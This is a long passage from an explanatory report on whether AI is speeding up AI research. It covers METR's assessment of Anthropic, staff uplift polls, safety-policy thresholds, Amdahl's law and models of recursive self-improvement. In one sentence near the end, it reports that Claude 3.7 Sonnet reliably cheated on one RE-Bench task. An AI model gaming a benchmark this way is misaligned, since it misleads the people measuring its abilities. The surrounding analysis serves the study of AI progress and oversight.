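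By October, the figure was around 12x for staff who used the most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

These polls are not good evidence of a threefold rise since March. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and the respondents may have been heavier users of AI. The March figure is also a median, while The Indian Express describes the October one as an average. A few high answers can pull an average well above the median. For example, the answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 46 have a median of 4 and a mean of 12.

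Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat below 4x, partly because METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

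Respondents also have to imagine how they would work without AI, which gets harder as their habits change. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Someone in that position may be right that AI helps a great deal but have little basis for choosing between estimates of 4x and 12x.

METR had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR recommended surveying more people and offering finer gradations. These changes would reduce random error, but not a tendency to overestimate that all respondents share.

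### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In results published in September 2026, the estimated share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the trend.

A 26% share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose a project has 100 tasks and Claude takes over the 26 easiest, which used to take 5% of the researchers' time. Even if Claude did them instantly, the researchers would save only that 5%. If those tasks had taken half of their time, they would save up to half. The index can also rise because Claude does work that people would have skipped.

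OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* the same month. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

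These results are closer to real work than most benchmarks, but OpenAI decided what counted as a research task and as a success. Calculating the uplift would also require knowing how long the interventions took and how much time people lost on failed tasks. For example, an agent that works for six hours still saves a lot of time if a researcher only has to correct it briefly, but it may save none if the correction takes all afternoon.

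### METR's access to Anthropic

Outsiders can't check most company figures, so METR's assessment of Anthropic is unusually valuable. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November.

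METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The newsletter essay *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- training compute and past improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and chips
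- headcount, and records of which staff contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, code counts and spending on AI agents
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also held about 15 interviews and met often with the two researchers it believes know the most about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

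METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

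METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. Even access to the full evidence might not settle whether the conclusions are right, because much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, says METR's team had some disagreements about the findings.

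According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that they interpreted the ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believed.

### What the capabilities index shows

The most important published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

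If the index had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025, for example, it would have risen by 19 points in the following year, which is almost two years of progress for Anthropic at the old pace. This reading assumes that one point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which is hard to verify when newer models are tested on much harder tasks.

The 95% interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 (close to a tripling) under alternative analysis choices.

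Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the improvement since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. In that case, its scores may be a better guide to real ability, and the higher estimate would be more credible.

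The estimated acceleration at Anthropic also depends on which models are included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR's estimate is higher because it also includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The report calls three of these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively, according to The Indian Express.

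These unreleased models help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. thezvi acknowledges that, judging by the public models alone, Claude Mythos Preview could have been a one-off improvement, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. For example, if an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 9, the index would rise by 19 that year, which looks like a 1.9x acceleration, but by only 10 the next year. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation because progress continued at the faster pace after Mythos Preview.

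The recent data cover only a few models over a few months, and all of the data come from Anthropic. The comparison also depends on the earlier period, and METR notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. If the typical rate were 12 points a year instead of 10, the same 19-point rise would be only about a 1.6x acceleration.

Like most benchmarks of AI research, the index is also limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress may have been slower on tasks whose goals are hard to define, such as the unpublished research questions on which Kirgis and colleagues tested agents. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at everything.

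### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Developers have always improved models partly by training them with more computing power, but steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration in progress. If a company triples its training compute every year, that growth supports the same pace of progress each year. Compute could explain a faster pace only if it began to grow faster, for example by a factor of six a year.

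METR had data on training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work and was confident that a change of this kind had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders can follow this reasoning but must rely largely on METR's judgement that the data support it.

Even with compute ruled out, AI may not be responsible for the acceleration, because Anthropic could also have hired better researchers, found an unusually productive training method or collected better data. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

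A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't necessarily mean that AI has doubled it. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would be multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This is only a rough guide, because the 80% refers to October 2026 while the index measures average growth over the previous year.

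AI's share may also differ between companies, since OpenAI's chief scientist gives automation only a lesser role in his company's acceleration.

A factor of about 1.7 is far below the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. The staff could still be right, because finishing their own work faster doesn't speed up every other step in making a better model. METR's interviews suggested that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, not by doing research autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but too hard to interpret to confirm the index's result on their own.

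METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

METR's estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at double the rate of AI progress if automation is a substantial cause. In 2026, several company reports and outside reviews examined whether Anthropic had crossed it.

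The February risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but found the published evidence inadequate. Besides the problems with the survey, METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its internal test suites and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR based its agreement partly on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

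Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

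The private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as quoted by Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

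The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic's public wording may have matched its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

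In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it was plausible that these models had already crossed what it calls the "early warning threshold". Both can be true because a company can set a warning level well below the point at which it expects serious harm.

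Later estimates also fell on or near the threshold:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | less than 2x |
| Anthropic's August risk report, private version | just under 2x, plausibly above |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97x |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
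| METR in November, from the capabilities index | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR in November, overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) |

The figures in the table all rely on Anthropic's internal data, so they are not independent, and they don't all measure the same thing. The August report compares the speed of research with what it would have been without AI. METR's November estimates compare the growth in capabilities with its earlier rate, whatever caused any change. The Opus 5.5 estimate, as reported by thezvi, is a lower bound, so it is consistent with a 2x acceleration.

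Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the threshold "has already been crossed". There is a good case for this, since METR's best guess is a doubling and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects the rate to double, so the company doesn't have to wait for conclusive measurements.

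One argument that Anthropic has not crossed the threshold is that the policy refers to AI capabilities in aggregate, while METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest progress Anthropic made before AI gave significant help, so using a slower period would overstate the acceleration. In addition, METR's range includes 1.5x, which would be below the threshold. Since the policy does not specify how certain Anthropic has to be, people can agree on METR's evidence and still disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold.

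Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He also emphasised METR's conclusion that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

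McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, arguing that details of what was driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That concern is reasonable for specific research methods, but Anthropic also has a financial interest in secrecy, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. A government body or another trusted reviewer could examine the full report without giving competitors the details, and thezvi suggests that Congress should ask for it.

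McCandlish promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where the company stands relative to the threshold.

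## From one faster step to faster AI progress

Making a better model takes many kinds of work, and a benchmark usually measures a speedup in only one of them. How much sooner the model arrives depends on how long that work used to take and what people do with the time they save. If the new model also speeds up work on its successor, the gains can compound. Economists and AI researchers have formulas for these effects, but they disagree about several of the numbers that go into them.

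### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does half of the work 52 times as fast, the speedup that Claude Mythos Preview reached on Anthropic's training code. That half now takes about one hour. The other half still takes 50, so the project takes about 51 hours and the team finishes 1.96 times as fast.

More generally, let *f* be the share of the original time that goes to the faster work, and *s* the number of times faster it becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged work still takes 1 − *f* and the faster work now takes *f*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

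overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

| Share of the work that gets faster | 4x faster | 52x faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08x | 1.11x | 1.11x |
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.96x | 2x |
| 90% | 3.1x | 8.5x | 10x |
| 99% | 3.9x | 34x | 100x |

The share of the work that gets faster, *f*, often matters more than the size of the speedup. Doing 90% of the work 4 times as fast saves more time than doing half of it 52 times as fast. Even if the faster work took no time, the overall speedup couldn't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). This limit is why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel made so little difference to Gemini's training time.

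This ceiling rises steeply as *f* approaches 100%. Anthropic argues in its essay that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because choosing them is only a "single-digit fraction" of the work. The ceiling is 11x if 9% of the work stays at human speed, and 100x if 1% does. But *f* has to be a share of all the time a project takes, including the days researchers spend waiting for training runs to finish. AI can take over nearly all of the researchers' tasks without shortening those waits.

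Amdahl's law also shows how Anthropic's staff could work 12 times as fast while AI multiplies the company's pace by only about 1.7. Both figures fit if the staff's own work used to take up about 45% of the time needed to improve a model. Both figures are very uncertain, so the 45% is only an illustration.

### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law holds only if a team does the same work before and after the speedup. In practice, people do more of whatever has become faster to do. A researcher who used to have time to code three ideas a week might now code thirty and keep the best. The extra ideas are probably worse on average than the first three, but they still have some value, so the law understates the gain.

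How much Amdahl's law understates the overall speedup depends on how well doing more of the accelerated work can substitute for the rest. The earlier calculation of research output from lines of code was based on the assumption that it can do so fairly well. With that type of formula, the overall speedup is *s* to the power of *f*, where *s* is the speedup of the accelerated work and *f* is its share of all the work. If half of the work becomes 52 times as fast, the overall speedup is 7.2x, compared with 1.96x under Amdahl's law.

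Speeding up one step can also create new work. Chan and colleagues expect people to spend more of their time checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. If the team in the 100-hour example spends 15 extra hours on checks, the project takes 66 hours and the speedup falls from 1.96x to 1.5x.

The share *f* also changes over time. Once AI has cut the 50 hours to one, that work makes up only 2% of the project, so any large further saving has to come from the other 50 hours. A model that can take over a new kind of work may therefore help more than one that does the old work even faster, but a benchmark with a fixed task measures only speedups of the old work.

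### Compute as a bottleneck

The number of AI systems doing research could soon grow much faster than the number of chips. A forum post, *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, points out that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen tenfold a year since 2022, while the hardware for running it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI workers by 25 each year.

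Those workers would also need chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If AI multiplies the supply of research labour but not of chips, many good ideas may have to wait to be tested.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes two camps of researchers in the dispute over this bottleneck. One expects software advances alone to compress several years of AI progress into one. The other agrees that progress would speed up, but expects harder problems or a shortage of computing power to keep the speedup from reinforcing itself.

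Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It describes how strongly companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change:

σ = % change in labour used per unit of compute ÷ % change in the price of compute relative to labour

If compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to labour and companies respond by using 5% more labour per chip, σ is 0.5. A σ of zero means that every researcher needs a fixed number of chips, so extra researchers without chips are useless.

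A standard formula connects σ to research output. Let *L* and *K* be the amounts of labour and compute relative to today, so both start at 1, and let *a* be labour's share of research spending today. Then

output = (*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*), which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. The table shows how output changes if labour starts at half of spending and compute stays fixed.

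| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x |

Output has a ceiling, however much labour AI supplies, only if σ is below 1. With a σ of 0.8, the ceiling would be 16x, so compute could be a bottleneck and still leave room for a very large acceleration.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from differences in the relative prices of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that experiments may have to get larger as frontier models do. If useful experiments have to be close to full size, the same chips can run fewer of them each year, and clever researchers will find it harder to make do with small ones.

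Some evidence suggests that better research can partly substitute for compute. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the chip time because it made better use of its experiments. Companies also seem to want more AI labour even when it competes with experiments for chips. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But the starting share may have been tiny.

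Other evidence suggests a bottleneck. In METR's speedrun experiment, agents soon stopped improving as their budgets grew, even though they could spend part of the extra money on more experiments. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts the same pattern in AI research generally, with more repetition and wasted effort as companies add agents and compute. If so, a thousand copies of a model might do much less than a thousand times the useful work of one copy.

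Data from inside Anthropic have not settled the question. METR tentatively found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data, according to Infobae. Readers can't check this finding because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, says some critics think Anthropic's progress mainly reflects its spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But total spending also pays for experiments and for running agents, so the critics could be partly right. When labour and compute grow together, it is hard to tell how much either would achieve without the other.

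Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could separate the effects of research labour and compute by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If they expect little from doubling the researchers alone, compute is probably the tighter limit.

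### Gains that shrink or grow with scale

Researchers and agents test most ideas on small models, and the gain can be very different on a large one. Suppose an idea removes a 20-second delay at the start of training. A two-minute run then takes 17% less time, but a 100-day run also saves only 20 seconds.

Other ideas become more valuable with scale. For example, an old training method might need 10 units of compute to produce a weak model and 10,000 to produce a strong one, while a new method needs 8 for the weak model and 1,000 for the strong one. A test on the weak model would show a gain of only 1.25x, although the gain for the strong model is 10x.

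Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that this second pattern has driven much of AI progress. In METR's account of their work, the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer and Chinchilla, a 2022 result on how to balance model size against the amount of training text. METR infers that an idea from the NanoGPT speedrun could carry over to frontier models if it scales well, as Muon did, but that tricks suited only to small models probably won't.

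Algorithmic progress is the decline in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it has been about 1.5x a year for pre-training at small scale and 2.5x a year at frontier scale. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8x and 98x, so measuring only small models would miss most of the progress at frontier scale.

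This matters for automated research because better algorithms may help little without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models, in which *A* is algorithm quality and *T* is training compute. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*. If both start at 10, raising *A* to 1,000 increases capability from 100 to 10,000.

Their alternative is an extreme case in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 now doesn't increase capability until the company gets new chips, because it doesn't have enough compute to take advantage of the better algorithms.

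However, researchers may have discovered so many algorithms that work best at large scale because AI companies kept buying more chips and looked for ways to use them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academics with few chips already do. The past difference between small and large scale may therefore not be a permanent limit.

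### When a feedback loop sustains itself

A better model can help researchers find the next improvement sooner, but that improvement may also be harder to find because people have already used the easier ideas. This feedback loop sustains itself only if AI's help grows at least as fast as the difficulty, so that each improvement takes no longer than the last.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling lets AI do twice as much research on the same chips. If the next doubling needs 1.6 times as much work, it will take 12 × 1.6 ÷ 2, or 9.6 months. If it needs 2.5 times as much work, it will take 15 months.

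| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |

In the first row, progress accelerates without additional chips or people. In the second, the loop just sustains itself, and efficiency grows exponentially. In the third, progress continues but slows down.

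Researchers often summarise this with *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the table, *r* is about 1.5 in the first row, 1 in the second and 0.76 in the third. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates *r* by comparing the past pace of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers who produced it.

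If the pattern in the first row continued forever, the times would add up to 60 months, so efficiency would become infinite after five years, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real process can do this, because every round takes some minimum time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, shows that a singularity is possible only if the time per round quickly approaches zero. If each round doubles efficiency but takes at least three months, efficiency can grow at most 16-fold a year, which is still very fast.

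A loop that does not sustain itself can also produce a burst of rapid progress. In the third row, suppose automation suddenly makes all research five times as fast. The first doubling then takes 2.4 months and the second takes 3. Efficiency doubles about 3.6 times in the first year and about twice in the second, compared with once in the year before automation. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, describes a similar result from a more detailed model on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. With an *r* of 0.7 and no additional compute, full automation still led to 3.5 years of progress in its first year.

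A fast year is therefore not proof of a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. In its simplest model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the loop amplifies itself. A loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is consistent with *r* above or below 1.

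### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried to calculate in September 2026 whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research:** how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff and the compute for experiments have each grown about threefold a year.
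- **The effect of efficiency on capability:** about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
- **The effect of capability on research effort:** how much more research a company can do when its best model gains one point on the index.

The loop sustains itself if the product is at least 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 ≈ 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15% to sustain the loop. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

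Data on this third quantity are scarce, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. They assume that AI gave engineers no net benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview is right, research productivity grew by about 9% per point. By this estimate, the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

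The gap could be much larger. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's own work, not the whole research process. If labour accounts for a third of research costs and σ is 1, four times as much labour would increase research output only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong.

Newer data could narrow the gap. An average since early 2025 would not show any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more as models improve. In Anthropic's polls, staff reported twice as much uplift from the best internal model of October 2026 as from Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would meet the 15% condition if the newer model scored less than about five points higher, but the polls are weak evidence and measure only individual work.

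The 15% threshold is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The next table shows the threshold for several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their other assumptions unchanged.

| Estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5x a year (pre-training, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5x a year (pre-training, frontier scale) | 18% |
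| 3x a year (pre-training, their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5x a year (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10x a year (all stages of development) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% from the rough calculation would already meet the threshold. But if research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's use of coding models suggests, the threshold would be higher. The calculation shows which measurements matter most, but it can't yet determine whether AI companies have reached the threshold.

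In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several limits that could stop an acceleration, such as shortages of data or compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that accelerates might soon run out of things to improve. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. AI may also improve one part of the training process but not another, and the total compute needed then follows the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Suppose two stages each use 50 units of compute and AI makes one 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and almost all further progress then depends on the other stage. Cunningham and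 colleagues call such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts".

They also warn that AI could rapidly get better at narrow tasks, such as optimising code, without a similar acceleration in its wider usefulness. The loop only needs models that are good at improving algorithms, and those models might still be poor at work whose results are hard to check.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. He estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

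His view depends on diminishing returns. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog, summarises the argument that each increase in AI's ability speeds up research by less than the one before, while further progress takes exponentially more compute and money. If returns stopped diminishing, complete automation would have a very different effect.

Naam's main evidence on AI's current abilities comes from OpenAI's internal research tasks. Models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and was similar in July alone. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score, Naam would expect it to complete coding tasks 16 times as long, about four hours, at the same success rate.

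He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. Still, a fully automated researcher would have to complete many such tasks in a row. If an agent completes each task 86% of the time, it will finish a ten-task project without help only about 22% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its own mistakes.

This is good evidence against full automation in the near future, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop. An assistant that needs frequent corrections can still save a researcher a lot of time, and METR found that AI was helping Anthropic mainly in this way. Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. METR's 1.9x estimate for Anthropic, published two months later, suggests otherwise. But it doesn't refute his argument about diminishing returns, since even a loop with an *r* below 1 can speed up progress for a while.

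The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, according to the later Noahpinion post. They find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit costs more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

### The case for an explosive loop

One of the strongest arguments on the other side is that AI can speed up its own progress through hardware as well as software, by helping to design better chips and earning money to buy more of them. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include these feedback loops in a model of the whole economy. They calculate that growth would become explosive if AI automated just 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research.

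The threshold is so low because the gains in different sectors reinforce each other. Companies can reinvest the extra output in more AI systems, which produce more goods and do more research. Chip research matters most in this model because it has had much weaker diminishing returns than other fields. Automating a chip research task does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary goods production.

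Halperin also co-wrote the September paper that found the loop too weak. The two results are compatible because the September calculation covers only software and leaves out the additional compute that AI's earnings could buy. It also measures the loop's current strength, while the 13% figure concerns what would happen after a certain amount of automation.

The 13% figure depends on the assumption that σ is 1 between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do. With a lower σ, the remaining human tasks would become a bottleneck, and adding AI workers would help less and less. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks quickly enough to offset them, much as the ceiling in Amdahl's law rises when *f* grows.

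Just above this model's threshold for explosive growth, growth might still take many decades to become explosive. In one illustrative calculation that ignores bottlenecks, fully automating software research, with a little automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also relies on several loops. It argues from past diminishing returns that progress would more likely than not accelerate if AI systems fully automated software research, or both software research and chip design. It describes an eventual acceleration as very likely if AI systems also automated chip production. The later loops are slower because building factories and power plants takes much longer than writing a new training program.

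The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the later Noahpinion post, argues that software alone could speed up AI progress. He says AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a program can check. He estimates that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person.

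This assumes that large parts of AI research are as easy to check as mathematics. A program can check a proof in minutes, but testing a new method for training large models may take weeks on thousands of chips. An automated researcher could spend that time on other ideas. But if the most valuable experiments are also the slowest, a researcher who works 50 times as fast will spend most of the week waiting for results.

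## Using the results in forecasts

To predict when AI will be able to do AI research on its own, forecasters need to know how fast AI is improving today. They also have to judge how much of the job AI still can't do when it scores highly on a benchmark, and how quickly it will learn to do the rest. The best-known forecast of this kind supported *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

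### The "benchmarks and gaps" method

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as an AI system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

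The forecasters started with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning engineering tasks. They left out two of the seven tasks, one because a model could do well by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI result so far was about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could average.

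To estimate when AI would get there, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores:

score = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches half of its ceiling, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises. With a ceiling of about 2.0, the curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

Next, they listed what a system with that score would still lack and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians.

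| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
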